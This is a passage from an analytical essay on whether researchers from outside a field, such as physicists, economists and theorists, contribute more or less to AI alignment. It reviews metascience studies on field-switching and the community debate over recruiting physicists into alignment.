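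*Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) later repeated the exercise for the US Army on a smaller scale. It identified 134 events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two portable missiles. Its definition of an event was broader than the original because it included management decisions and some ideas that the Army never adopted. Most of the events came late in development.

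Lyons and colleagues considered a longer window. They noted that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century and found important events all along the way. They decided against it because the Army wanted to know why this tank was so much better than the last one, and quantum theory wouldn't have explained that.

But they also warned readers not to conclude that basic research was unimportant. They thought it had supplied the foundations of these weapons, usually well before each programme started. Their caution was sensible, because looking back over a short window can identify what helped a particular project succeed, but not what the project could have done without.

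### Basic research behind medical advances

In 1976 two medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, published a similar study of heart and lung medicine. According to Speaking of Research, a website that defends experiments on animals, they asked 40 physicians to name the most important advances of the previous 30 years. Specialists then voted for a top ten. Comroe and Dripps examined about 4,000 articles and judged about 2,500 of them essential to those advances. Their history of the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, went back to what people in ancient times knew about electricity.

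Comroe and Dripps reported that 62% of the key articles described basic research and that 41% came from work that was not clinically oriented at the time. The figures differ because basic research can have a clinical purpose. A scientist might study a basic question about blood vessels while hoping to help patients with high blood pressure. They counted work as clinically oriented even if the article mentioned a disease only in passing, so 41% is probably a low estimate of research done without patients in mind.

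People often cited the study to argue for more spending on basic research. Richard Smith criticised it in 1987 as unscientific, because Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians, how many specialists replied or how they combined the votes. Grant, Green and Mason took up Smith's call for a better study in *From bedside to bench* (2010) and concluded that the original, as published, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

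Grant and colleagues then designed their own method and applied it to the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed experts to choose five important advances. The top three were mechanical ventilation, steroids given before birth, and replacement surfactant, a substance that helps a premature baby's lungs stay open. For each advance, they collected recent papers and kept the most-cited 5%. They did the same with everything those papers cited, and repeated the process to go further back. Between 2% and 21% of the research behind the advances was basic, with a time lag of about 17 years.

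This method is easier to repeat than asking experts to judge thousands of articles, but it has serious problems of its own. It classified each paper by its journal, so papers in *Immunology* counted as clinical investigation, although a commenter on the Speaking of Research post pointed out that most of them report basic research. Grant later told the website that the classification was too crude. Following citations may also miss the oldest contributions, since scientists rarely cite a discovery that all their readers already know.

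Papers with no classification, the "unknown" group, were the largest group in any generation of papers, at about 40%. If a generation had 21% basic papers and 40% unknown ones, the true basic share could be anything from 21% to 61%. The upper end is almost exactly what Comroe and Dripps reported, but it would require every unknown paper to be basic.

Grant and colleagues changed both the field and the method, so their result of between 2% and 21% can't simply replace the original 62%. Newborn care may depend less on basic research than heart and lung medicine does, or the new method may find less basic research in any field. Applying the new method to the original ten advances would help to separate these explanations. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their numbers. Their criticism of the original study doesn't depend on those numbers, because a method that nobody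 can repeat is weak evidence even if its answer is right.

### Choosing a window for an alignment idea

How far back we trace also changes which disciplines get credit for learning from human preferences, an alignment technique. A five-year window before the 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues mostly includes work on deep reinforcement learning, so machine learning gets nearly all the credit. A twenty-year window adds robotics researchers who had people train machines by demonstrating or rating behaviour. A century-long window adds the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled how people choose between two things, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published the formula for such comparisons that the 2017 paper uses.

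These windows suit different questions. Looking back a century makes sense when deciding whether governments should fund basic research in psychology. It helps little when deciding whether an alignment team should hire a psychologist next year, because machine-learning researchers could find Thurstone's work in a library. A shorter window is usually better for hiring because it is more likely to show which people had to be involved.

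The base rate also becomes harder to define as the window gets longer. With a five-year window, a list-maker could try to count everyone who worked on training AI systems from human feedback. With a century-long window, the equivalent group would include every psychologist and statistician who studied how people make choices, many of whom died before anyone could build AI.

A long window also favours older disciplines. Machine learning has existed as a named field only since the 1950s, so tracing any idea back a full century will lead to some other discipline. In the invented tally, 9 of the 20 contributions drew on an idea from outside machine learning, but with a long enough window all 20 would. A very short window has the opposite bias, because it may include only the machine-learning researchers who adapted an older idea and miss the people who had it first.

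The worst choice is to use different windows for different entries. A list-maker who knows that sparse autoencoders have roots in neuroscience may trace them back to the 1990s, but stop at the most recent paper for a method with a less interesting history. Suppose 3 of the 9 outside ideas in the invented tally qualify only because the list-maker traced them further back than the rest. Using the shorter window for every entry would reduce the share of outside ideas from 45% to 30%, while using the longer one might raise it well above 45%. The list-maker should choose two or three windows before starting, apply each to the whole list, and report all the results.

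## What studies that count failures as well as successes say about outsiders

Tracing starts from a method that worked, whichever tracing window a list-maker chooses, so it can't show how many outsiders worked on the same problem and failed. Researchers in other fields have captured some failures like these by studying ordinary papers, rejected applications to doctoral programmes and losing entries in scientific contests. Their results seem to conflict. In some studies people do worse the further they move from what they know, and in others people from distant fields do best.

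### The pivot penalty

The largest study is *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature*. It covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. A pivot is a move away from a person's earlier work, so being an outsider is a matter of degree.

To measure a pivot, Hill and colleagues recorded how a new paper's references were spread over journals, then did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years. They compared the two lists with a formula based on the angle between them:

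pivot = 1 − (new · old) ÷ (‖new‖ × ‖old‖)

The dot means multiplying the two figures for each journal and adding up the results. The bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared figures. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a physicist used to take 80% of her references from a physics journal and 20% from a machine-learning journal, and a new paper reverses those proportions. Her pivot is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.53.

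About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. Patents showed the same downward pattern. Work with a larger pivot was also less likely to be published.

In 2020, many scientists switched to studying COVID-19 for reasons unrelated to how their previous projects were going. Papers about COVID-19 attracted unusual attention, but among those papers, impact still fell as authors moved further from their earlier work. This makes it much harder to argue that people change direction because their research is already going badly, and that the move itself isn't what hurts them. However, scientists still chose whether to switch, and the rush to publish may have been hardest on those with the most to learn.

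An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of research, praised the study's data and broad applicability but thought it had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also raised other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards. If scientists are slow to appreciate newcomers' work, counting citations too early would exaggerate the penalty.

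The evaluator was also concerned that the study uses journals instead of fields, which affects what it can show about disciplines. A researcher can pivot a long way without leaving machine learning. Someone who has spent years on image recognition and then writes a paper about deceptive language models will cite a very different literature, and the formula will register a pivot even though that person is an insider by training. The pivot penalty is therefore a penalty for changing topics, which includes changing disciplines.

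### Doctoral students who change subject

Established researchers who change fields leave behind a reputation and a network as well as knowledge. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had little reputation or network to lose. It used all 171,347 applications for PhD programmes at one large public research university between 2013 and 2023, including those the university rejected.

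An applicant counted as a pivoter if their most recent degree was in a different subject from the programme, which was true of 38.5% of applications. The study measured how far apart two subjects were using published estimates based on the wording of about 10 million abstracts.

Changing subject slightly lowered an applicant's chance of admission. Among people who applied to the same programme in the same year with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, the average change of subject reduced that chance by 0.80 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.0%. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grades, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect.

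Pivoters who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, the average pivoter's rate of graduating was 10.7% below that of a comparable student who had not changed subject (95% interval: about 1% to 19%). Pivoters published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

Xiang and colleagues also checked whether pivoters were more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort, since a group with an ordinary average can still produce more than its share of top performers. They found no sign of this for citations. For publications, the simplest of three measures of pivoting suggested an advantage, but the two that accounted for distance did not.

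The study doesn't follow rejected applicants to other universities. If admissions committees reject the strangest candidates and those people go on to make the largest discoveries, the results wouldn't show it. But if committees demand more of pivoters, the pivoters they admit should be unusually good. Those who enrolled did no better than anyone else.

Some pivots are also smaller than the word suggests. Among the most distant tenth, the most common was from physics to astronomy and astrophysics, which many physicists would not consider leaving their subject. A recommender who published in the new field also seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, although this result was statistically significant only under the two alternative measures of pivoting. A physicist who has already worked with an alignment researcher may therefore have better prospects than one who has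 only read about alignment.

### Contests with visible losers

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer cash prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems from 26 companies. They call the method broadcast search, because a company announces a problem to everyone instead of choosing whom to ask. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases for years.

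InnoCentive's records include the people who did not win. Of the 14,659 people who downloaded at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. The companies judged entries without knowing who had sent them, and declared 49 of the 166 problems solved.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 entrants and got 320 complete replies. They asked people to rate a problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), with 4 meaning at the boundary. Entrants who rated the problem as more distant were more likely to have won, after controlling for who chose to enter, how long they worked and how familiar they were with similar problems.

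Jeppesen and Lakhani write that each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. They almost certainly mean 3.3 percentage points in the probability of winning, because the coefficient in their model implies a rise of roughly 15% or more in the odds, whatever the starting point. That would be a large advantage, since only about 12% of the people in the survey sample had won.

The estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or twice the estimate. Without the statistical adjustments, distance and winning were only weakly correlated (0.09). Winners were about twice as likely as losers to answer the survey, though Jeppesen and Lakhani found no sign that this distorted the result.

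"Distant" is also relative here, because the average rating was 2.9, which means the typical entrant placed the problem within their own expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that success would fall again at very large distances. They think their data don't show this because people with nothing relevant to offer didn't enter.

Their examples suggest that some successful outsiders brought methods from their own fields. One company could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology it had observed in its research. A specialist in protein crystallography solved the problem with methods common in her field. In another contest, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist all won prizes for different ways of delivering a food-grade polymer. Overall, 72.5% of winners said their solution was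 partly or wholly based on something they or others had already developed.

The study found that women who entered were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this because women are often excluded from the centre of scientific communities, which makes them social outsiders. But they also suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident of their solution. The same could be true of people from distant fields, who might not enter a chemistry contest unless they already had an answer.

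The contests also left out the people who knew the problems best. If a company's scientists solve 80 of their 100 problems and post the other 20, and outsiders solve 6 of those, then outsiders account for every solution on the website but only 7% of all 86 solutions. Outsiders are useful to this company because its own scientists had already solved the problems that suited them.

Winners reported spending an average of about 112 hours on a solution and losers about 33. If those averages hold for all 993 entrants, and each submitted one entry, people spent about 38,000 hours on these contests, more than four fifths of them on entries that won nothing. The companies could ignore those lost hours because they paid only for success, but an organisation that employs outsiders pays for the failures as well.

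### Surprising combinations and long expeditions

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hill's. They trained a model on past papers to predict which topics would appear together the following year, and which journals would be cited together. They counted a combination as surprising if the model gave it a low probability. They used about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents, but limited the analysis of impact to those published by 2000 so that citations had time to accumulate.

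Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of topics were about twice as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Those with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were about four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely.

Shi and Evans then looked at who wrote such papers, and distinguished three kinds of unusual background. An author may have published in an odd mixture of fields, a team may include people whose fields are rarely combined, or authors may publish in a journal far from their usual ones, which Shi and Evans call an expedition. All three were associated with a higher chance of a hit, expeditions most strongly. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. In patents, expeditions had no significant relationship with impact, perhaps because inventors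 cross between fields so often that it is unremarkable.

Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers in medicine had unusually surprising combinations of topics, but their combinations of cited journals were less surprising than average. They think this is because disciplines award prizes for advances within their own boundaries. If they are right, a list of influential ideas based on prizes would include fewer ideas from distant fields than one based on citations, even if both covered the same science.

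The main weakness of the expedition result is that Shi and Evans could observe only papers that had survived peer review. Suppose insiders and outsiders each send 100 papers to a journal, and 10 papers in each group are good enough to become hits. The editors trust insiders more, so they accept 50 papers from insiders and 20 from outsiders, including the best 10 from each group. Among published papers, 20% of the insiders' and 50% of the outsiders' become hits, although the two groups submitted equally good work. Shi and Evans themselves expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how sceptical reviewers are of new work.

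The same filter affects Hill's study in the opposite direction. If reviewers are harder on work that involves a large pivot, the pivots that get published should be better than pivots in general. Published pivots still do worse than work without a large pivot, so the penalty across all attempts may be larger than the published figures suggest. This assumes that reviewers can recognise good work from outside their field. If they mostly reject the best of it because it is unfamiliar, the published figures could overstate the penalty.

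### Outsiders who wait for an opening

Studies of papers and contests also leave out people who could have contributed but stayed away. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading scientist died unexpectedly early. Outsiders here were people who had not collaborated with that scientist. The researchers compared how many papers were published in these areas, and how often other scientists cited them, with the same figures for similar areas whose leading scientists had not died.

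After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the area and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had seemed reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while the star was alive.

Premature deaths are hard to predict, so this study comes closer to an experiment than most. It doesn't show that a random outsider would do well, because the people who entered had judged that they had something to offer. But it does show that few contributions from outsiders can reflect social relations within a field as well as the outsiders' abilities, since a count taken before the star's death would have found few such contributions.

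Sociologists debated similar questions in the 1980s, using X-ray astronomy as an example. In *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh examined whether scientists at the margins of a field are especially likely to innovate. They called one possible advantage "focused naïveté", a useful ignorance of what everybody in the field assumes. Dean Keith Simonton and Roger Handberg each published a response in 1984, and Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both. Jeppesen and Lakhani cite the exchange as part of a debate over how to measure marginality and how much it matters.

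Measuring who is an outsider is especially hard in a new field. Riccardo Giacconi, whose team detected the first X-ray source beyond the solar system in 1962, had trained in cosmic-ray physics. He was an outsider to astronomy by training, but X-ray astronomy hardly had a community for him to be outside of, and he soon became one of its central figures. Scientists can also be marginal because they are young or work at an obscure institution, and someone who is marginal in one of these ways may be central in another. Jeppesen and Lakhani cite Handberg in explaining their solution, which was to ask people how far they felt from the problem.

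### How the results can all be true

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | Who is an outsider | Failures included | Outcome | Result for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | Someone citing different journals from before | Published papers that few people cite | Top 5% by citations | Worse with distance |
| Xiang and colleagues | Applicant with a degree in another subject | Rejected applicants, students who don't graduate | Admission, graduation, publications, citations | Slightly worse or no different |
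| Jeppesen and Lakhani | Entrant who rates the problem as distant | Losing entries | Winning a prize | Better with distance |
| Shi and Evans | Authors publishing far from their usual journals | Published papers that few people cite | Top 10% by citations | Better with distance, except in patents |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Someone who had not worked with the star | Published papers that few people cite | New papers and their citations | Better after the star's death |

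The sharpest conflict is between Hill's study and Shi and Evans's, because both examine millions of papers and use citations as the outcome. But they measure different kinds of distance. Hill's compares the literature a paper uses with the literature its author used before, while Shi and Evans's compares the journal where a paper appears with its authors' usual journals.

A physicist who publishes in a biology journal but relies on her usual physics literature makes a small pivot and a long expedition. If she instead reads biology for the first time and publishes work based on it in a physics journal, her pivot is large and her expedition is short. Both studies could therefore be right if outsiders do well when they apply methods they have mastered to another field's problem, and badly when they have to learn a new body of knowledge.

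The contests fit this explanation, since the crystallographer used crystallography and most winners adapted an existing solution. But nobody seems to have tested it by applying both measures to the same papers. Stricter peer review of outsiders could also account for some of the difference.

Who chooses to take part also matters. InnoCentive's outsiders picked one problem out of many because they thought they could solve it. PhD applicants commit to years in a subject before they know which problems they will work on. Scientists who switched to COVID-19 responded to an emergency, whether or not their skills suited it. Unsurprisingly, people do best when they can look at a problem first and ignore it if they have nothing to add.

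The contests also gave outsiders a problem that insiders had already defined. Each company worked with InnoCentive's staff to write a two- or three-page statement of what a solution had to achieve, so outsiders did not need to know which questions in toxicology were worth asking. In ordinary research, choosing the question is a large part of the work, and knowing the field helps.

Finally, prizes and citations reward different things. A company pays for a solution that meets its criteria, even if nobody else hears of it. Other scientists cite a paper partly because it is relevant to their work. A newcomer may solve a problem without knowing how to interest the people who study it.

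### Whether outsiders fail more often but win bigger

Defenders of outsiders can accept that the average outsider does worse and reply that the average doesn't matter, because science advances through a few exceptional results. A group that fails more often could still be worth having if its successes are larger.

Hill's top-5% result shows that large pivots are less than a third as likely as small pivots to be highly cited. This counts against the usual form of this argument, because if large pivots were a gamble with a poor average and a good chance of a major success, they should be over-represented among highly cited papers. Xiang and colleagues likewise found no reliable advantage in the top fifth of students.

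The argument could still hold at higher levels of quality. As an invented example, suppose the quality of insiders' projects follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders' projects have a lower average, −0.8, but a larger standard deviation, 1.3. The table shows the chance that a project from each group exceeds increasingly high thresholds.

| Threshold | Insider project | Outsider project | Outsider's chance relative to insider's |
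|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5% of insider projects | 5% | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| Best 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 1.4 |
| Best 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.025% | 2.5 |

In this example, someone who looked only at the top 5% would conclude that outsiders were worse even at producing excellent work, which is not true of the very best work.

A list of 20 influential ideas would equal about 0.3% of the 6,442 safety and ethics papers that Roytburg mapped, which is closer to the lower rows than to the top one. Under the invented curves, insiders and outsiders would have nearly equal chances at that level. Hill's result therefore can't rule out an advantage for outsiders among the few ideas that a tally records.

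But an advantage that appears only for successes too rare for the data to cover needs its own evidence. The curves above produce one because they assume that outsiders' results are much more spread out than insiders'. With equal spreads, outsiders would fall further behind as the bar for success rose. Shi and Evans offer some support for the advantage, since they found that surprising combinations were more strongly related to impact for the top 1% of papers than for the top 10%. However, that result is about the combinations in a paper, and insiders can make surprising combinations too. Anyone who uses the "win bigger" argument for alignment should say how rare they expect the wins to be, because the evidence favors insiders for successes as common as one paper in twenty.

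### What applies to alignment

Nearly everyone who works on alignment has pivoted into it, so the pivot penalty doesn't neatly separate insiders from outsiders. The useful comparison is between a physicist and an image-recognition specialist who both move into alignment, rather than between a physicist and someone who has always worked on it. The specialist's move is probably shorter if the work involves training language models, but it may not be if the work involves proving theorems about ideal agents, which a mathematician might find more familiar.

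If the explanation based on familiar methods is right, it also matters what kind of outsider someone is. Bergemann and Morris, the economists with a grant from the Alignment Project, are applying mechanism design, which they already know well. A physicist who retrains as a machine-learning engineer gives up much more of her expertise. The economists would therefore be more promising, but the explanation is untested even in the sciences it came from.

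The contest results apply best to parts of alignment where people can check an answer. For example, one team could train a hidden objective into a model and challenge anyone to find it, and the team would know who was right. Jeppesen and Lakhani think this kind of search requires a clear statement of the problem and of what counts as a solution. The problem that OpenAI described in 2023, how to train a model that nobody can reliably check, lacks such a statement, so a company that made it a contest would have no dependable way to choose the winner.

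The citation studies also provide much less evidence about who solves the alignment problem, because they measure influence on other researchers. As with sparse autoencoders, that influence is not the same as making systems safer.

None of the studies observes everyone who tried. The data from Hill and from Shi and Evans leave out projects abandoned before publication. Xiang and colleagues come closest to observing people who give up, because they can see which enrolled students don't graduate. At InnoCentive, 13,666 people downloaded a problem and never submitted a solution. Some probably lost interest quickly, while others may have worked for weeks and failed. The records don't show which were which, or whether the people who gave up came from nearby or distant fields.

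## What the past record says about recruiting more outsiders

Even a correct rate ratio for alignment, based on everyone who tried, would describe only the outsiders who have already come, and the next ones may be quite different.

### The average recruit and the next one

Many early outsiders chose alignment when it paid badly and few of their colleagues took it seriously. They had usually found the problem on their own and thought they had something to offer. A programme that advertises places and pays a salary will attract different kinds of people, including some who mainly want a job.

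Suppose 10 physicists entered the field early and 3 of them made a contribution that got onto the list. A funder who sees that 30% success rate pays for 100 more physicists and expects 30 more contributions. If the later recruits succeed at a tenth of the early rate, the funder will get 3. At $200,000 per recruit, each contribution will cost about $6.7 million instead of the expected $670,000.

The programme could still be a good idea, because the alternative is to spend the money on insiders, whose success rate may also have fallen. Suppose 100 early insiders made 5 listed contributions, so the physicists' rate was 6 times theirs. The next physicist, with a 3% chance of making one, is a better choice than the next insider if the insider's chance is 1%, but a worse choice if it is 4%. The past ratio of 6 is compatible with both.

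Statisticians distinguish the average effect of a treatment on people who received it from its average effect on people who did not. *Gains in Life Expectancy Associated with Higher Education in Men* treats the second as more relevant to policy, since only men with less schooling could still get more. The equivalent for alignment is what physicists outside the field would add if they joined. That group is still too broad, because a programme would persuade only some of them, and it would also pay some who were coming anyway. If 40 of the 100 later physicists would have joined without the programme, and they contribute at the same rate as the rest, the programme adds 1.8 contributions instead of 3.

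The next recruits could also be better than the first, because low pay and low status may have kept out excellent people with families to support. A salary would remove that obstacle.

### When outsiders face a higher bar

Hiring outsiders by a stricter standard can make them look better than insiders, just as stricter peer review can. Suppose 100 insiders and 100 outsiders apply to a laboratory. In each group, 20 people would do work worth 1 on some scale, 20 would do work worth 2, and so on up to 5. The two groups are equally able, so outside training adds nothing. The laboratory judges everyone's ability correctly but distrusts unfamiliar CVs, so it hires insiders whose work would be worth at least 3 and outsiders whose work would be worth at least 4.

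| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest value hired | 3 | 4 |
| Number hired | 60 | 40 |
| Average value of those hired | 4 | 4.5 |
| Value of the best person refused | 2 | 3 |

The outsiders' whole advantage comes from the hiring rule. Their average of 4.5 is also higher than the 3 that another outsider would add. But the best outsider the laboratory refused is still better than the best insider it refused, so a stricter bar for outsiders is a good reason to hire more of them, whether or not their training is useful.

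Outsiders can also outperform insiders when both groups face the same hiring standard. Suppose the laboratory hires everyone worth at least 3, and 100 outsiders apply, of whom 20 are worth 2, 20 are worth 3 and 60 are worth 5. The outsiders it hires are again worth 4.5 on average, but the best applicant it rejects from either group is now worth 2, so it has no reason to prefer outsiders for the next place.

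Economists had this problem when they tested for discrimination by banks. If borrowers from one group repay their loans more often, the bank may have held them to a higher standard, or the group may contain more people who were certain to repay. Average repayment rates can't show which explanation is right, and the average performance of a laboratory's staff has the same limitation.

### What physics adds to a physicist

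A physicist who does well in alignment may do so because of her training in physics, or because she is very able or cares enough about the problem to leave a career for it. An insider might also have learned the useful physics from a textbook.

Suppose an ordinary insider has a 1% chance of making a listed contribution and the physicist has a 3% chance. A machine-learning researcher as able and motivated as the physicist has a 2% chance, which would rise to 2.5% after six months of studying the relevant physics. Half of the physicist's advantage over the ordinary insider then comes from ability and motivation, a quarter comes from physics that an insider could learn, and only the last quarter requires a physicist's training. A funder who knew this might look for able and motivated people in every field, and pay some insiders to study physics, before setting up a programme for physicists alone.

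### The dispute over physicists

People in the field have argued about this since December 2024, when John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of important ones, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He explains this partly by selection. Some newcomers take on a hard problem, correctly realise that they are getting nowhere, and leave, while others pick an easier problem, get results that funders can see, and stay. Still others glimpse the hard part of a problem, don't see where to start, and go back to something easier.

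Wentworth's main exception is physicists, who in his experience tend to see a way to start on the problem as soon as they understand the hard parts. He thinks the work takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, but that the field has instead recruited fairly typical science undergraduates through effective altruist student clubs. A commenter from the MATS fellowship disputed this, saying that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates.

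Wentworth does not insist on a physics degree, and his own highest degree is an undergraduate one. In the comments, he said that raw intelligence was necessary but that he valued physicists mostly for how much applied mathematics they know. He wrote that people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that work there. He thought people could in principle learn most of this on their own if they stayed motivated.

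This is a better argument than the claim that clever people do better. It also partly answers the objection that insiders could read the physics themselves, because someone who has never come across a tool won't know which textbook to read. It is also consistent with the prize contests, where some outsiders won by applying methods from their own fields.

Wentworth's evidence is weaker than his argument. He points to people at ILIAD, a theory conference, who saw ways to tackle the hard problems. But physicists who had looked at alignment and seen nothing they could do had little reason to attend. Seeing a way to tackle a problem also doesn't guarantee progress on it. Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and guessed that persisting with the wrong approach had been as big a problem as choosing easy work.

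The most direct reply came from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who founded the training programme ML4Good and directs the French Center for AI Safety. Segerie said people had more or less tried the idea and it had not worked. About two years earlier, Segerie had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI that lets people correct it, and had recruited mainly for intellect, approaching students at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

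According to Segerie, the people who later succeeded in the field were motivated, reasoned well and were willing to share their work online, but they were not the school's top students. They had also read the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that has drawn many people into AI safety.

Very able people have many other options, and alignment offers few quick rewards, so a programme that selects for ability alone may mostly attract people who will leave. ML4Good therefore uses several indicators to choose its participants.

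But Segerie's experience doesn't test Wentworth's proposal very closely. Olympiad medallists and students may have the ability without the years of technical study that Wentworth thinks matter most. Segerie expected the objection that they were too young, and replied that even a little experience was better than speculation. Another commenter, who seemed to have inside knowledge of the French work, said that it had not tried to recruit PhD students. The effort was also small. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet write in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* that the non-profit behind the unit Segerie led had four employees and about 20 volunteers, who also worked on climate change and biological risks.

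Segerie and Wentworth also want different things from a recruit. Segerie thought the most productive recent work on AI risk included a proposed law, companies' safety commitments and demonstrations of deceptive models, none of which needed much physics. Wentworth wants progress on the hard technical problems, so the two could disagree about whether recruiting a group of physicists had worked even if they agreed about everything the group had done.

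### One theorist at OpenAI

Segerie's other example was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022 for a two-year leave. The team hoped debate would benefit from theorems about how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much more powerful machine.

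Aaronson's best-known result at OpenAI was on another subject, a way to watermark AI-written text. A language model picks each word partly at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces some of that randomness with a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect, and it leaves the quality of the text unchanged. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind uses something very similar in Gemini. Aaronson says he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, although he now runs a group in Texas that is looking for one.

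Segerie did not think this work had really helped AI safety, and objected that Aaronson had stuck to techniques he already knew. But familiar techniques seemed to be what helped outsiders in the contests, and here they produced a working method. Whether it was a success depends on what someone wanted from him, since a person worried about superintelligence may see little value in watermarks, while a teacher trying to catch cheats would be glad of them. Google DeepMind deployed a similar scheme, so it is also unclear how much would have been lost without him.

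Aaronson's case counts somewhat against Wentworth, since Aaronson is a theorist with plenty of mathematics and still made his best-known contribution on a more tractable problem than the one he was hired for. But he is not a physicist, and Wentworth had written that a doctorate in almost any other technical field does not give people comparable skill.

### How little a few recruits can show

Even an outstanding group may produce no major successes if it is small. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that roughly one in 50 gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad wins a major science prize, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates. If a programme recruited 20 people who each had a one in 50 chance of doing work of that standard in alignment, there would be a 67% chance that none of them did, so the group would probably look like a failure. Judging it after only two years would make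 that more likely, since such work can take much longer.

Estimating the rate of more ordinary successes also takes more than a handful of people. If 10 recruits all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard. Segerie's comment doesn't include the number of people who came to the symposium or the number who then left the field, so nobody can use it to calculate even a rough limit like this.

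Segerie's conclusion that motivation mattered more than intellect may also partly reflect how participants were selected. When organisers choose everyone for intellect, participants differ little in it, so other differences will seem to explain who succeeds. Even among people selected this way, small differences in ability go with differences in later work, at least in mathematics. VoxEU's *Invisible geniuses* reports that each extra point in the Olympiad, out of 42, went with 2.6% more mathematics papers over a lifetime and 4.5% more citations. Alignment may reward different qualities, but recruiting only for motivation would also be risky.

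Where recruits work could matter as much as what they know. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a physics PhD student asked how to find out whether they could contribute. Some recommended MATS for its mentors and the chance to argue with other researchers, while others warned that it would push the student towards easy problems. Wentworth wants physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. If he is right, the record of physicists who joined existing teams understates what a separate group could do.

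### Measuring what a recruit adds

A fellowship could measure the value of the next recruit by following applicants just above and just below its admission threshold. The two groups are much alike, so a difference in what they do later is probably due to being admitted. The organisers would have to follow people they refused and people who quit, as well as those who finished. They could, for example, count how many in each group have produced a useful result three years later.

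| | Just admitted | Just refused | Added by a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 8 percentage points |
| Insiders | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 2 percentage points |

In these invented figures, the outsiders and insiders who got in did about equally well. But most of the capable insiders who were turned down found another way into the field, while more of the outsiders went back to their old fields. A place given to an outsider therefore added four times as much as a place given to an insider.

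With so few people, luck could easily produce that gap. A study would need about 330 outsiders on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 20%. Even MATS, with 804 finalists in one round, would probably have to combine several rounds or share data with other fellowships. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in a rare outcome, such as a listed contribution, would take about 770 on each side.

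Before admitting anyone, the organisers should decide what counts as a useful result and when to measure it. They should also ask judges to rate the work without knowing who got a place or what each person studied. Otherwise people could argue about the results as they do about Aaronson's watermark, with each side choosing the standard that suits it.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness did something close to this in medicine. Their paper, *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to a research training programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1965 and 1975. It compared those who attended with similar applicants who passed the first screen but did not get in. Those who attended were twice as likely to choose research. They also published and won grants at higher rates, according to NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive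 Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019).

These results are encouraging for recruitment programmes because a place also let doctors avoid being drafted to fight in Vietnam, so many probably applied for reasons other than a love of research. However, the comparison relies on recorded characteristics. If interviewers picked the keenest doctors and nobody recorded their keenness, some of the difference would have appeared without any training.

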